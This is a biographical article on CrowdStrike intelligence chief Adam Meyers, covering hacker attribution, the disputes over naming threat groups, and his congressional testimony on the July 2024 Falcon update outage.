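# Adam Meyers: his career in threat intelligence and at CrowdStrike

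## From penetration tester to head of intelligence at CrowdStrike

Adam Meyers is senior vice president of Counter Adversary Operations at CrowdStrike, an American computer security company. His division studies hacking groups and hunts for them inside customers' systems. He joined in 2011, before the company had launched publicly, and has led its intelligence work since then. People outside the security trade know him mostly as CrowdStrike's public voice on hackers, and as the executive who apologised to Congress in September 2024 after a faulty company update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Nicole's *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (2026) reports that he still speaks publicly on the subject, most recently at the company's latest conference, where he discussed attackers who let AI agents carry out whole break-ins. Most of the record of his career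 comes from biographies and his own interviews, and CrowdStrike sells the intelligence he talks about.

Threat intelligence is research into who attacks computer networks, how and why, so that defenders can act on it. For example, analysts might warn a bank that a criminal group has started phoning help desks to get passwords reset, and describe what the callers tend to do once they have access to the network.

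Attribution means working out who is behind an intrusion. Analysts compare what intruders leave behind, such as fragments of code, rented servers or notes in a particular language, and group the intrusions that seem related. CrowdStrike calls such a group an activity cluster until it knows enough to name an adversary, its word for the people behind attacks as distinct from their tools. Sometimes the evidence also points to a state, an institution or a person, though seldom with certainty. In a Korean-language interview with Bang (2026), *크라우드스트라이크 "알려진 AI해킹 빙산 일각...6개 에이전트 추적"*, Meyers discussed recent attacks on South Korean financial institutions. He thought Chinese-speaking criminals were the likely culprits and had "moderate confidence" that they were after money. Pressed for a percentage, he said that moderate meant above 50 percent, but that he preferred the words because numbers can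 confuse. CrowdStrike had also pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, but stressed that this was an inference from circumstantial traces, not a firm identification.

Much of the raw evidence comes from the Falcon sensor, a program that customers install on their laptops, desktops and servers. The sensor records activity on the machine, blocks what looks like an attack and exchanges data with CrowdStrike's cloud. In his testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Meyers said that the company sends out new detection settings ten to twelve times a day. These content updates change what the sensor looks for but not its code. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor the whole machine and is harder for intruders to switch off. A fault there can also crash the machine. Meyers described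 his job as getting intelligence into the products quickly, so that stopping an attack on one customer helps defend all the others.

### From university to SRA International

Meyers earned a bachelor's degree in political science and computer science at George Washington University. Potomac Officers Club's *Adam Meyers, Senior Vice President of Intelligence at CrowdStrike* reports that he worked in technical support while at the university, and that he managed the network for the 2000 Democratic National Convention. When Bang asked whether political science had helped his career, Meyers said no. He said he had been doing penetration tests on the side (breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find weak points), cared more about security than about his courses, and got the degree to please his parents.

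After university he tested systems for a defence contractor. He told Cyber Magazine's *The Cyber Interview* (2025) that this work led him to exploit development, which means writing code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. Out of curiosity, he then moved into reverse engineering, which means taking a finished program apart to find out how it works. While tracking threats with other researchers, he came across malware that criminals were using to pass their traffic through infected computers. Meyers could watch the traffic and see whom they were dealing with. He said this gave him a passion for hunting such people down and "finding out who they were and how to stop them". This is his own account, given years afterwards, but the skills he describes are the ones attribution needs, since reverse engineers are often the first to notice that two intrusions share a piece of code.

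The contractor was probably SRA International, a Virginia company that sold technology services to the US government. Meyers spent almost ten years there before September 2011, and his job included penetration tests. An undated SC Media notice, *Adam Meyers, principal, Information Assurance Division SRA International*, describes him as an engineer who consulted for clients on short and long projects. He rose to director of cyber security intelligence. MeriTalk's *Adam Meyers*, a biography from his early time at CrowdStrike, gives the fullest account of the SRA years. According to that biography, he investigated breaches and looked for unknown flaws, travelling widely in Africa and in South and Central America. He also oversaw a laboratory that tested new technologies for security lapses, and he set the technical direction of Cyberlock, an SRA product with commercial and government customers.

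His work for the State Department belongs to the same period, and descriptions of it differ. CrowdStrike's current biography, *Adam Meyers*, says he draws on "prior experience at the U.S. State Department", which a reader could easily take for a government job. Andrew Garbarino, the subcommittee's chairman, introduced Meyers in 2024 as a key technical lead "supporting" the department's Cyber Threat Analysis Division. He said Meyers led a team of reverse engineers and incident responders and represented the division at meetings between governments. That wording matches MeriTalk's almost line for line, so Garbarino was very likely reading from a supplied biography, and his introduction does little to confirm it independently. MeriTalk also places the State Department work within Meyers's job at SRA, along with other work he did there for clients. CrowdStrike's list of his past posts includes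 SRA but no position at the department. He was almost certainly a contractor, though none of these accounts says so explicitly or gives dates for the assignment.

### Joining CrowdStrike

George Kurtz, Dmitri Alperovitch and Gregg Marston founded CrowdStrike in 2011. Kurtz had been chief technology officer at the antivirus company McAfee, where Alperovitch ran threat intelligence, and both had seen Operation Aurora up close. Aurora was a series of break-ins at Google and other Western companies. Google disclosed the attacks in January 2010 and traced them to China. Meyers told the subcommittee that the security tools of the day failed to detect the intruders, and CrowdStrike began in the wake of that failure.

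Meyers, who was not a founder, joined CrowdStrike in September 2011, five months before its public launch. He told Cyber Magazine that he was one of the "launch employees" and built the intelligence programme from the ground up. His first title was director of intelligence. He still held it when IDGA interviewed him for *You Don't Have a Malware Problem, You Have an Adversary Problem!*, some time after the August 2012 Shamoon attack on the Saudi oil industry. He was a vice president by October 2014 and had the same rank in 2017, when he appeared on The Cipher Brief's podcast *CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers on Identifying Cyber Criminals*. He later became senior vice president of intelligence, and in August 2023 he took charge of the newly formed Counter Adversary Operations.

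### The adversary argument

CrowdStrike's founding claim was that its customers had an adversary problem, not a malware problem. The company now presents this as the conviction on which Meyers built his division, and he has repeated it for more than a decade, but the company was using it before it became recognisably his. Kurtz made the claim in the launch post of 21 February 2012, in which CrowdStrike (2012) also announced $26 million from investors. To concentrate on malware, he wrote, was to study the gun and ignore the shooter. Attackers were "fast to change their weapons" because malicious files were easy to replace, but "slow to change their methods" because exploring a network and finding what was worth stealing took human effort. A defender who knew those methods could force attackers to change what was hardest to replace. Fortune (2015) traced the idea to Kurtz's visits to beleaguered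 McAfee customers, who in his view needed software built around the tradecraft of spies more than another antivirus product.

Meyers argued in a question-and-answer piece, CrowdStrike's *The Adversary Manifesto* (2014), that malware was a symptom of the real problem, the people behind it. His example was a booby-trapped document sent by email. When the victim opens it, it crashes the program that reads it. During the crash, a small piece of hidden code, called shell code, takes control and tells the computer what to do next, such as saving a file and running it. Good shell code is hard to write because it has to get past the computer's defences in the few ways still open, so attackers reuse it. A defender who has learned to recognise it can block the next document that contains it, and the attacker then needs new shell code.

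The example is a good one, but it supports only part of the claim. Shell code is itself a tool, though one that is hard to replace, and a detection rule for it works whether or not anyone knows who wrote it. Meyers shows that defenders should target whatever is hardest for an attacker to replace. Identifying the attacker helps for a different reason, which Kurtz explained more plainly. Nobody can protect everything equally well, so it helps to know who might attack and what they want. Meyers made a similar point when he said that a hospital or a bank can use intelligence to learn which groups target its industry and what they use.

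Jen Easterly, then director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian networks, expressed the opposing view in a similarly worded sentence. "We don't have a cyber security problem - we have a software quality problem," she said in a September 2024 speech reported by SANS (2024). She wanted more secure products rather than more security products, with software makers carrying the burden. CISA has asked them to eliminate entire classes of defect, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands to a database through, say, a website's search box. Eliminating a class of defect shuts out every attacker who relied on it, including those nobody has heard of. On this view, organisations that have to live with the software they already own should install updates promptly and get the basic controls right.

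The most useful evidence on how well updates alone protect a defender comes from *Software Updates Strategies* (2022), which tests different update policies against real campaigns by advanced hacking groups, often working for states, between January 2008 and January 2020. Even with immediate updates, roughly one campaign in four could still have succeeded. A more realistic delay of up to a month multiplied the odds of compromise by five. Advance knowledge of vulnerabilities that were not yet public helped only organisations that updated at short intervals, and only a little. A follow-up, *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023), called for moving liability for defective software from its users to its builders, which is close to Easterly's position.

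The fivefold difference requires no intelligence about any attacker, and an organisation that is months behind on its updates should probably start there. Meyers has the stronger argument on the one campaign in four and on intrusions with stolen passwords, where there may be no flaw to patch and no malicious file to find. CrowdStrike (2026) classed 82 percent of its detections in 2025 as free of malware. That figure is the company's own and covers its own customers. It also doesn't support only Meyers's side, since a second check at login stops many thieves without anyone knowing who they are. But in 2023 Meyers was already describing attackers who talked their way past the second check. To stop them, a defender has to recognise how an intruder behaves after logging in, and having watched the same people before helps a great deal. Knowing that they work for a particular government matters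 less, except in deciding what to guard first.

### Counter Adversary Operations

If methods matter more than files, the people who study intruders' methods should work closely with the people who look for intruders. For most of its history, CrowdStrike kept the two groups apart. Meyers ran the intelligence team, while a service called OverWatch did the threat hunting, searching customers' systems for intruders that automatic detection had missed. On 8 August 2023, CrowdStrike (2023) announced that it had combined them as Counter Adversary Operations, headed by Meyers.

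Meyers gave speed as the reason for the merger. CrowdStrike tracks what it calls breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first entry and the move to a second machine. In 2023 the average was 79 minutes and the fastest case took seven, so an analyst's report that reached the hunters the next morning would come too late. Meyers told the trade publication CRN, in *5 Big CrowdStrike Updates On Threat Hunting And Intel*, that the merger let the company link intelligence to hunting and act on it much faster. Hunters tell analysts what they see an intruder doing, analysts work out whether they have seen the intruder before and what will probably come next, and the hunters use that to look for the intruder elsewhere. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s evolution in counter-adversary operations* (2023), a report on an interview segment that CrowdStrike sponsored, gives much the same explanation.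 By the company's measurements, the average had fallen to 29 minutes in 2025, so the problem Meyers described has grown. It is harder to tell whether the merged division catches more intruders than the two separate teams did, because breakout time measures only how fast attackers move.

According to CrowdStrike, the division had more than 500 people in 2026. It works around the clock and employs analysts, threat hunters, linguists, reverse engineers, AI researchers and specialists in geopolitics. Meyers says he based it on lessons from government intelligence agencies about tracking an opponent and reporting on them over many years.

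The number of adversaries has also grown, again by the company's own count. Meyers put it at more than 70 in October 2014. Nine months later Fortune printed "more than 50", which suggests that the total depends on who is counting and what they include. The figure was around 185 in *#009 CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers On The Biggest Cyber Threats*, a podcast from his time as senior vice president of intelligence, probably from about 2022. Meyers told Congress under oath in September 2024 that it was "over 250". In February 2026 the company put it above 281, having named 24 new groups the year before.

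A fourfold rise in eleven years does not mean four times as many attackers. Meyers said in 2014 that what CrowdStrike calls an adversary can be one person or thousands, and the company reached its latest figure by adding the year's new names to the old total. Some of the growth must also come from CrowdStrike having more customers, and therefore more sensors, and more analysts to study the data.

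## How CrowdStrike names hacking groups, and the dispute over names

Every adversary on CrowdStrike's list has a two-word code name, which the company calls a cryptonym. The second word indicates the country behind the group or, where no state is involved, the motive. The first word distinguishes the group from others with the same second word.

| Second word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PANDA | China | OPERATOR PANDA |
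| BEAR | Russia | FANCY BEAR |
| KITTEN | Iran | CHARMING KITTEN |
| CHOLLIMA (a mythical winged horse) | North Korea | FAMOUS CHOLLIMA |
| SPIDER | Crime for profit | WIZARD SPIDER |
| JACKAL | Hacktivism, or hacking for a political cause | DEADEYE JACKAL |

According to CrowdStrike's *Naming Adversaries and Why It Matters to Your Security Team*, the second word in the name of a state hacking group is the country's national animal, though the use of "Kitten" for Iran suggests that the company applies this rule loosely.

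Some CrowdStrike names are more informative than others. Meyers and his colleague Rob Sheldon explain the name OPERATOR PANDA in *Naming Names*, an early 2025 CrowdStrike article. PANDA means that the group works for the Chinese state, and OPERATOR alludes to its targets, telecommunications companies. In FANCY BEAR, BEAR means Russia, but an outsider couldn't tell from FANCY that the group belongs to Russian military intelligence. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA is a North Korean group, and FAMOUS is also uninformative. The analyst or team that made the attribution picks the first word. It can be arbitrary, but analysts often allude to a tool or technique they have seen the group use, or borrow a word that other researchers already know.

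CrowdStrike says its naming scheme dates from the company's launch in 2011 and does not credit any individual with creating it. Meyers has led the team that assigns the names since that year, so he is responsible for how the company has used the scheme, even if he did not devise it.

### How a group earns a name

Analysts begin with intrusions, using records from the Falcon sensor, evidence from break-ins that customers hired the company to investigate, malware samples, and conversations from criminal forums. They usually start an activity cluster from a shared technique, tool or server.

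Then the analysts test the links. A shared tool may be weak evidence if anyone can download it, and criminals complicate the analysis by renting ransomware and servers from one another. With a suspected state group, analysts also consider the politics, such as which government would want what the intruders took. They weigh competing explanations against the evidence, and other teams in the company review the result before the group gets a name.

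In written testimony from January 2025, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Unconstrained Actors* (2025), Meyers said CrowdStrike gives a group a code name once the company has "a reasonably robust confidence level" in its attribution. By then it had named 64 PANDAs, 20 of which it had seen recently. It was also following many other clusters that probably had ties to China but did not meet that standard.

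Outsiders can't check whether CrowdStrike has met a "reasonably robust" threshold, but the company does seem to hold back names even when a name would make good publicity. In October 2026 it published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, about a campaign in which attackers stole data from financial institutions. Meyers was apparently discussing these attacks when he told Bang he had "moderate confidence" about the motive, which was evidently not enough for CrowdStrike to name the attackers.

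The standard was tested much more publicly after the 2020 SolarWinds breach, in which intruders reached the software company's customers by tampering with its Orion product. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, testified about the breach to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in February 2021. He used StellarParticle, CrowdStrike's label for the activity cluster, and named neither Russia nor any particular BEAR. Meyers and Sheldon say this was policy, because CrowdStrike does not accept another organisation's attribution without verifying it independently.

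Few people now doubt who was responsible for the attack. Kemba Walden, a former acting national cyber director, called it Russian without qualification at a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing in January 2025, and Cyber Daily lists StellarParticle among the names for the group best known as Cozy Bear. The explanation for Kurtz's silence comes from CrowdStrike, but it is believable, because a company that attributed attacks for publicity would probably have done so at a Senate hearing. Still, the senators could not learn who was responsible from the name they were given.

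### The objection in Congress and the reply

Brandon Wales objected to the public use of such names when he testified alongside Meyers in January 2025. Wales, a former executive director of CISA, by then worked for SentinelOne, a competitor of CrowdStrike. He accepted code names for analysts' own tracking, but said that in public, words like "typhoon" (Microsoft's term for Chinese groups) and "panda" obscure the fact that foreign militaries and intelligence services are planning attacks on systems people depend on. In his written statement he was harsher, calling the names "fanciful marketing terms". Mark Green, the committee's chairman, said he took the point to heart, but still used Microsoft's term when he then asked Meyers to explain "each of the typhoon operations".

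Meyers and Sheldon published their reply the following month. Most of it is about the difference between recognising a group and knowing who its members are. Quite a few security firms can tell that the same people carried out two break-ins, but very few can go what they call the "last mile" and tie the activity to specific people or an institution. A code name lets a firm warn others about a group before it knows who the members are, and the name can stay the same when analysts learn more or a ministry reorganises.

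One agency can also run several groups, as Meyers and Sheldon note of China's Ministry of State Security. A defender who hears only that the ministry is in the network doesn't know which of its teams to look for, and the teams may work quite differently. A code name also lets a police officer with classified information about a group discuss it with a victim without revealing which office the group works from.

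These reasons justify having code names, but not a separate set for each firm. Meyers and Sheldon defend separate sets mainly on the grounds that firms see different evidence. CrowdStrike sees activity on its customers' computers, while a phone maker or a telecommunications company sees other activity, and duties to customers often prevent them from sharing their data. For example, one firm might link ten intrusions, while another links seven of those ten with five more that the first firm never saw. The two firms may not have found the same group. If they adopt one name anyway, the first firm takes on five intrusions it has had no chance to examine, along with any mistakes in them.

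### Numbers, weather and animals

Mandiant, a security firm that Google bought in 2022, used to number the hacking groups it tracked. It called the Russian group that CrowdStrike calls COZY BEAR APT29, where APT stands for "advanced persistent threat". Meyers and Sheldon grant that numbers never run out, but say they are hard to remember and mean little to anyone who hasn't read the reports behind them.

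Microsoft once named groups after chemical elements, of which there are only 118. According to CyberScoop's *Google’s solution to hacker name confusion?*, Microsoft also used trees and volcanoes. In April 2023 it switched to weather terms, with Typhoon for Chinese groups, Blizzard for Russian ones, Sandstorm for Iranian ones and Tempest for those seeking money. CrowdStrike's animal names work in much the same way. Some people in the industry complained that the first words made names like Strawberry Tempest and Pistachio Tempest sound like ice cream or cocktails.

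On 24 July 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) replaced Google's numbers with two-word code names, using CASTLE for China, RELIC for Russia, ION for Iran, NEPTUNE for North Korea and COMET for criminals. Google argued, much as Meyers and Sheldon had the year before, that numbers gave defenders too little context and that tracking groups shouldn't be "an exercise in memorization". CrowdStrike has more or less won the argument about format, since both of these large rivals now use names built like its own. Its animals are also easier to guess, because someone who has never seen the key might connect a panda with China, but probably not a castle.

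### Do the names confuse defenders?

As more firms adopt this format, each group gets more names. When Google changed its name for the Russian group Sandworm from APT44 to SANDWORM RELIC, SecurityWeek listed thirteen other names for it, including VOODOO BEAR, Seashell Blizzard, Iron Viking and TeleBots. An analyst who reads about Seashell Blizzard in one report and VOODOO BEAR in another has to know that they are the same group to use the reports together.

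At least some of the confusion in that list comes from firms that renamed a group or never settled on one name for it, rather than from differences in evidence. FROZENBARENTS, for example, was a second name for the group inside Google, where Mandiant and another team had kept separate naming systems for years. Iridium, the name of a chemical element, is presumably left over from Microsoft's old scheme.

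Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, and Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, want a single public naming system that belongs to no vendor. They argued for one in June 2025 in *Call Them What They Are*, published by Just Security. They point out that medicine has standard codes for diseases and NATO has standard names for foreign aircraft and missiles. They believe the same is possible for hacking groups, but that the will to do it is missing.

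Hacking groups are harder to identify than aircraft. Two air forces that photograph a bomber can agree that it is the same bomber, but security firms infer a hacking group from scattered traces, and two competent firms may disagree about which activity belongs to it. Meyers was careful about this in January 2025, when he said that OPERATOR PANDA "likely overlaps" with what others call Salt Typhoon. Diseases are a better comparison, because doctors can disagree about a diagnosis and still share a list of codes. A neutral naming system could likewise have an entry for each well-established group and let firms dispute which intrusions belong to it. Sandworm would be an easier group to start with than a cluster that one firm found last week.

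Easterly and Martin also object that Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon sound alike, although the first spies on telecommunications companies and the second prepares to disrupt American infrastructure, threats that call for very different responses. CrowdStrike's names for them, OPERATOR PANDA and VANGUARD PANDA, are harder to mix up. But PANDA identifies only the country, and a reader would not learn from VANGUARD that the group might cut off water supplies.

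### Glamour, marketing and blame

Easterly had raised another objection while she was still at CISA. In an August 2024 speech reported by Cybersecurity Dive, she said the industry gives villains names that "imply power and charisma", and proposed "scrawny nuisance" and "doofus dingo" instead. Other security people worry that some names don't sound threatening enough. In The Wall Street Journal's *Cyber Cops Have a Problem*, Ferhat Dikbiyik of the security firm Black Kite said most board members won't find a group called Gingersnap very sinister. Both objections could be right, since attackers and company directors are different audiences, but both are based on impressions. Some security chiefs told the newspaper they like the silly names because they can remember them.

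The charge that the names are advertising is harder to dismiss. Easterly and Martin argue that a vivid name is memorable and ties the group to the firm that coined it. CrowdStrike says it prints its adversaries on T-shirts. Meyers and Sheldon call code names a "technocratic measure" for analysts. The names may well have begun that way, but a numbered list would also have served analysts, without the promotional appeal. This doesn't make the attributions wrong, but it gives each vendor a commercial reason to keep its own names, in addition to the reasons about evidence.

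Another objection is that code names let governments off lightly. Wales said that in no other theatre of conflict would the United States throw "a veil over our adversaries". Easterly and Martin think that when the attribution is clear, people should just say China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Meyers and Sheldon answer that the second word of each code name already indicates the country, and that they have no wish to spare anyone. They call for more effective diplomacy or a "more muscular approach" towards all four states. Meyers's testimony supports their answer, because he named China, North Korea and Iran outright and used the code names to identify particular groups within each.

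The critics' argument is stronger for newspaper headlines, where FANCY BEAR often appears without the words "Russian military intelligence" and most readers don't know what the name means. Anyone writing for the public can easily fix this by putting the country next to the code name. Wales accepts code names among analysts, and Meyers already names the countries in public, so they disagree less on this point than their exchange suggested.

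### The agreement with Microsoft

On 2 June 2025 CrowdStrike (2025) announced that it would work with Microsoft to match the two companies' names for hacking groups. Their analysts had already matched the names of more than 80 groups. For example, CrowdStrike's VANGUARD PANDA was Microsoft's Volt Typhoon, and its VENOMOUS BEAR, a Russian group, was Microsoft's Secret Blizzard. Others had drawn up such lists before, mostly by comparing what firms had published and guessing which groups were the same, but this time the people who tracked the groups compared their information directly. A post under Meyers's name explained that CrowdStrike wanted a "Rosetta Stone" for translating between systems, and that a single standard "is not practical and may not be possible". The two companies planned to lead a small working group to keep the list current.

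In ITPro's *Confused at all the threat group names?*, Meyers called the agreement a "watershed moment" and said that adversaries hide behind "the confusion created by inconsistent naming". Four months earlier, he and Sheldon had dismissed recent criticism of code names as misguided, but they had also said that the industry should do more to align its reporting. They had proposed that firms periodically assess the most serious threats together, as American intelligence agencies do in their National Intelligence Estimates. His support for the agreement was therefore consistent with his earlier position, though he had now taken up one of the critics' main complaints. Easterly and Martin welcomed the agreement but said that it would fall short if it stopped at cross-referencing.

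Google and Mandiant agreed to contribute, as did Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks. Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, told ITPro that he doubted all other vendors would follow. He also wasn't sure they should, because competing views leave more room for critical thinking about attribution.

More than a year later, there is little evidence of whether the matching has helped. When CyberScoop described the effort in the summer of 2026, it listed the same participants and gave no new total. The companies had promised defenders faster decisions, but their announcement included no measurement of how much time defenders were losing to the confusion. Google's new scheme is the clearest sign of how far the cooperation goes. Google Threat Intelligence Group keeps other vendors' names searchable on its platform and says it wants its system to be easy to map to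 theirs. It also warns that exact matches between firms' groups "are rarely possible", which makes it hard to be very optimistic about a Rosetta Stone. In his June 2025 post, Meyers complained that defenders shouldn't have to work out whether COZY BEAR was the same as APT29, UNC2452 or Midnight Blizzard, and Google's scheme has since added another name, ICE RELIC.

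## The 2024 outage and his testimony to Congress

Content updates to CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor are one way customers receive what Meyers's division learns about attackers. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows computers around the world, 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate (Fortune, 2024). Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, shops closed and some American 911 centres stopped working. The outage also affected federal agencies, including the Social Security Administration and CISA. Parametrix, an insurer whose figures a congressman cited at the later hearing, estimated that the outage affected a quarter of Fortune 500 companies and caused $5.4 billion in losses.

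Two months later, on 24 September, Meyers testified before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security. Mark Green, the committee's chairman, said he had hoped to hear from George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive. Nobody explained at the hearing why the company had sent Meyers instead. He knew the subject and the audience, since the updates carry his intelligence division's work and he had been briefing congressional staff for weeks. But some of the questions were about software testing and customer contracts, which he didn't run. He couldn't say how many validators had checked the update or what help CrowdStrike had given rural Mississippi, and he offered to find out.

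### The missing input

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, published in August 2024, gives the fullest explanation of the fault. Its account begins in February 2024, when the company released a version of the sensor with a new template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange messages. The template defined 21 inputs, or pieces of information, that a detection rule could examine when such a message passed, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

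The mismatch did no harm for almost five months. The first rules written for the template had a wildcard for the twenty-first input, which matched any value, so the sensor never had to read that input. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which required a particular value there. A program called the Content Validator had already checked the file and passed it, because its checks were based on the definition and treated the sensor as supplying 21 inputs.

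When Windows next reported a message of this kind, the sensor tried to compare the twenty-first input with the rule. Its list had only 20 entries, and nothing in the code stopped it from reading past the end, so it tried to read an invalid memory address. An ordinary program that does this usually crashes alone, but this part of the sensor runs in the kernel, so Windows crashed too.

Meyers told the subcommittee that the failure was like moving a chess piece to a square that isn't on the board. This comparison is closer to the company's analysis than his prepared statement, in which he blamed "an extra input for which there was no defined action". According to the analysis, the rule did define an action, but the input was missing. His wording makes the new update sound like the anomaly, although the mismatch had existed since February and testing had missed several chances to find it.

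Repairing the computers was slow at first because many could not restart properly. Someone had to go to each machine, start it, delete the faulty file and restart it. Meyers said he had offered to drive ten hours to help one customer. CrowdStrike then made a USB drive that removed the file, and on 22 July it introduced an automated method, which Meyers credited with most of the recovery.

Meyers testified that about 99 percent of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July. CrowdStrike calculated this by comparing the number of connected sensors with the number before the update. That number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so almost every affected computer was probably running again. The figure doesn't measure how long airlines or hospitals took to clear their backlogs.

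### Why every customer got the update at once

When Green asked whether updates went out globally all at once, Meyers said this one had gone to all customers in one session and that the company had since changed its practice. CrowdStrike had been more careful with the sensor's program code, sending each new version to its own computers first and then letting customers choose to stay one or two versions behind.

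Content updates skipped these steps because CrowdStrike regarded them as configuration information, not code, and wanted to release them quickly. Meyers said that threats sometimes change minute by minute, and that the company had sent 10 to 12 updates a day for as long as it had used them. The validator had been in place for more than a decade, and to his knowledge this failure had never happened before.

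It was still a poor guide to the risk, because the sensor acts on these settings inside the kernel. In his opening statement, Eric Swalwell, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, described a faulty 2007 update from Symantec, another security company, that had also crashed Windows computers. Symantec then began releasing updates in stages, moved code out of the kernel and built a way to restore computers automatically to a working state.

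Meyers said CrowdStrike now treated content updates as code, and he didn't believe this was an industry standard. If Swalwell's account is right, at least one competitor had been releasing updates gradually for years. Swalwell had wanted to know whether CrowdStrike ever considered the Symantec case, but he did not raise it again during his questioning.

### The apology and the changes

In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), Meyers wrote that "we let our customers down" and that the company was "deeply sorry this happened". He repeated the apology several times in person and did not try to blame Microsoft. Green praised his humility, and the hearing was mostly friendly.

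Some of the changes he described address this fault. The sensor now checks that its list of inputs is long enough before reading from it. When CrowdStrike builds the sensor, its software compares the number of inputs a template defines with the number the code supplies. The company also hired two outside software security firms to review the sensor's code and the process for testing and releasing it.

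The other changes concern how CrowdStrike releases updates, which go first to its own computers, then to customers who have signed up as early adopters, and then to everyone else. If computers start crashing, the company can withdraw the update before it goes further. Customers can choose whether each of their machines gets updates early or late, delay them further, or refuse them. Meyers told Troy Carter, a Louisiana Democrat, that CrowdStrike could not override their choice, even for an urgent threat. He also warned that customers who delay updates lack the latest intelligence in the meantime.

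When Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, asked what else had changed, Meyers said that customers' control over when they receive updates would prevent another such outage. Staged release probably matters more, because it limits the damage from unforeseen faults, while checking the inputs only prevents a repeat of this one. Control over timing protects a cautious customer only if somebody else receives the update first. Green seems to have thought staged release mattered most too, since he called the simultaneous release his biggest concern and had no further questions once Meyers said it had ended.

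### Speed and quality control

In a written question after the hearing, Green cited a Semafor article of 12 September in which almost two dozen former employees claimed that CrowdStrike put speed ahead of quality. He asked whether the company would attribute the outage to a lack of quality control. Meyers answered "No" and pointed to "rigorous testing and validation" throughout the development of its software and settings. He also denied that employees suffered from rushed deadlines and excessive workloads, noting that the workforce had grown every year. Green also asked how many quality-control complaints the company had received from employees in the past year, but Meyers gave no number.

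His "No" is hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's own analysis. The company tested the new template with a fixed set of 12 automated test cases, and every rule in them had a wildcard in the twenty-first place. The analysis lists the lack of a test with a specific value there as one of the causes of the crash. CrowdStrike had also stress-tested an early rule, which passed, but it did not require such a test for each later rule. It therefore relied on the validator to check the rules it released on 19 July.

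Delta Air Lines, which later sued CrowdStrike, alleges that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error, according to a judge's summary quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. CrowdStrike's description of the fault makes this allegation very plausible. A Windows machine with the affected sensor would have crashed as soon as its programs exchanged a suitable message, which Windows programs do all the time.

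Meyers gave a narrower defence at the hearing. When Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, asked whether someone had gone outside the company's procedures, Meyers said staff had followed the process and the validator had failed. That clears the individual employees, but it means the process was inadequate, which most people would call a quality-control problem. It doesn't prove the former employees right about the reason, because a team with plenty of time can also forget to test the twenty-first field, and no evidence at the hearing showed that a deadline caused the omission.

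In one written answer, Meyers understated the repairs. Green asked whether CrowdStrike had since created the missing test, and Meyers replied with a passage about the new checks inside the sensor, which are a different safeguard. He could have answered yes, because according to the August analysis, automated tests now tried a specific value in every field of every existing template.

Swalwell asked whether the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that had investigated earlier incidents, should examine the outage. Meyers promised full cooperation but didn't say whether he thought the board should. An independent review could have tested the former employees' claims against internal records. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission have since asked for information about the outage and about how CrowdStrike recorded revenue from certain customers, according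 to *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in the company's March 2026 annual report.

### Does security software need the kernel?

Swalwell said some of CrowdStrike's competitors had called its use of the kernel dangerous and thought it better to send such updates to an ordinary program. Meyers answered that the kernel gives security software speed and the power to block attacks, as well as visibility and protection against tampering. He said that Scattered Spider, a criminal group, regularly broke into the kernel to switch off a computer's defences. Software outside the kernel has a hard time stopping an intruder inside it.

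Lee pressed him on whether there was any other way. Meyers said that using the kernel was the most effective way, given how Windows worked at the time. She pointed out that the most effective way is not the only one, and he replied that using the kernel was the industry standard. Later, when Andrew Garbarino, the subcommittee's chairman, asked about rivals who said that CrowdStrike's practice went against industry standards, Meyers said he wasn't aware of any that applied.

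Meyers gave good reasons for keeping part of the sensor in the kernel, but they are weaker reasons for processing new settings there, which is what Swalwell and Lee had asked about. A small component in the kernel could watch for attacks and block them while an ordinary program read each new file and passed it simple instructions. This design would be somewhat slower, and the ordinary program would need protection from tampering. But on 19 July the missing input would most likely have crashed that program and left Windows running, with the computer less well protected until somebody fixed the sensor. Meyers accepted that a crash outside the kernel does less damage, but added that failures happen there too.

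Swalwell also asked about Apple, whose tighter limits on kernel access might have prevented a similar outage on Macs. Meyers said that each system had advantages and drawbacks, and that CrowdStrike had products for Windows, Apple and Linux. The company evidently thinks it can protect Macs well enough to sell the service, but this doesn't show that it could have protected Windows, as it was then built, without kernel access.

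In June 2025 Microsoft announced a Windows platform on which security products can run outside the kernel, with a private preview due the following month. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Windows Security Platform* (2025) lists CrowdStrike among the partners, along with competitors such as SentinelOne and Sophos. CrowdStrike had said in its August 2024 analysis that it moved functions out of the kernel as Windows allowed, but that "significant work remains" before a strong product could work entirely without a kernel driver. Meyers had likewise limited his answer to Lee to the current design of Windows, so the new platform does not in itself refute his argument. It will test whether products built on it are as hard for an intruder to disable as those in the kernel.

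Microsoft has moved faster on how updates are released. When it made its June announcement, SecurityWeek reported that it had told the security companies in its partner programme that updates "must be gradual", with staged groups of computers and monitoring. This was much the same as the new CrowdStrike practice that Meyers had described to Congress nine months earlier, when he said he didn't think it was an industry standard.

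### Who should pay

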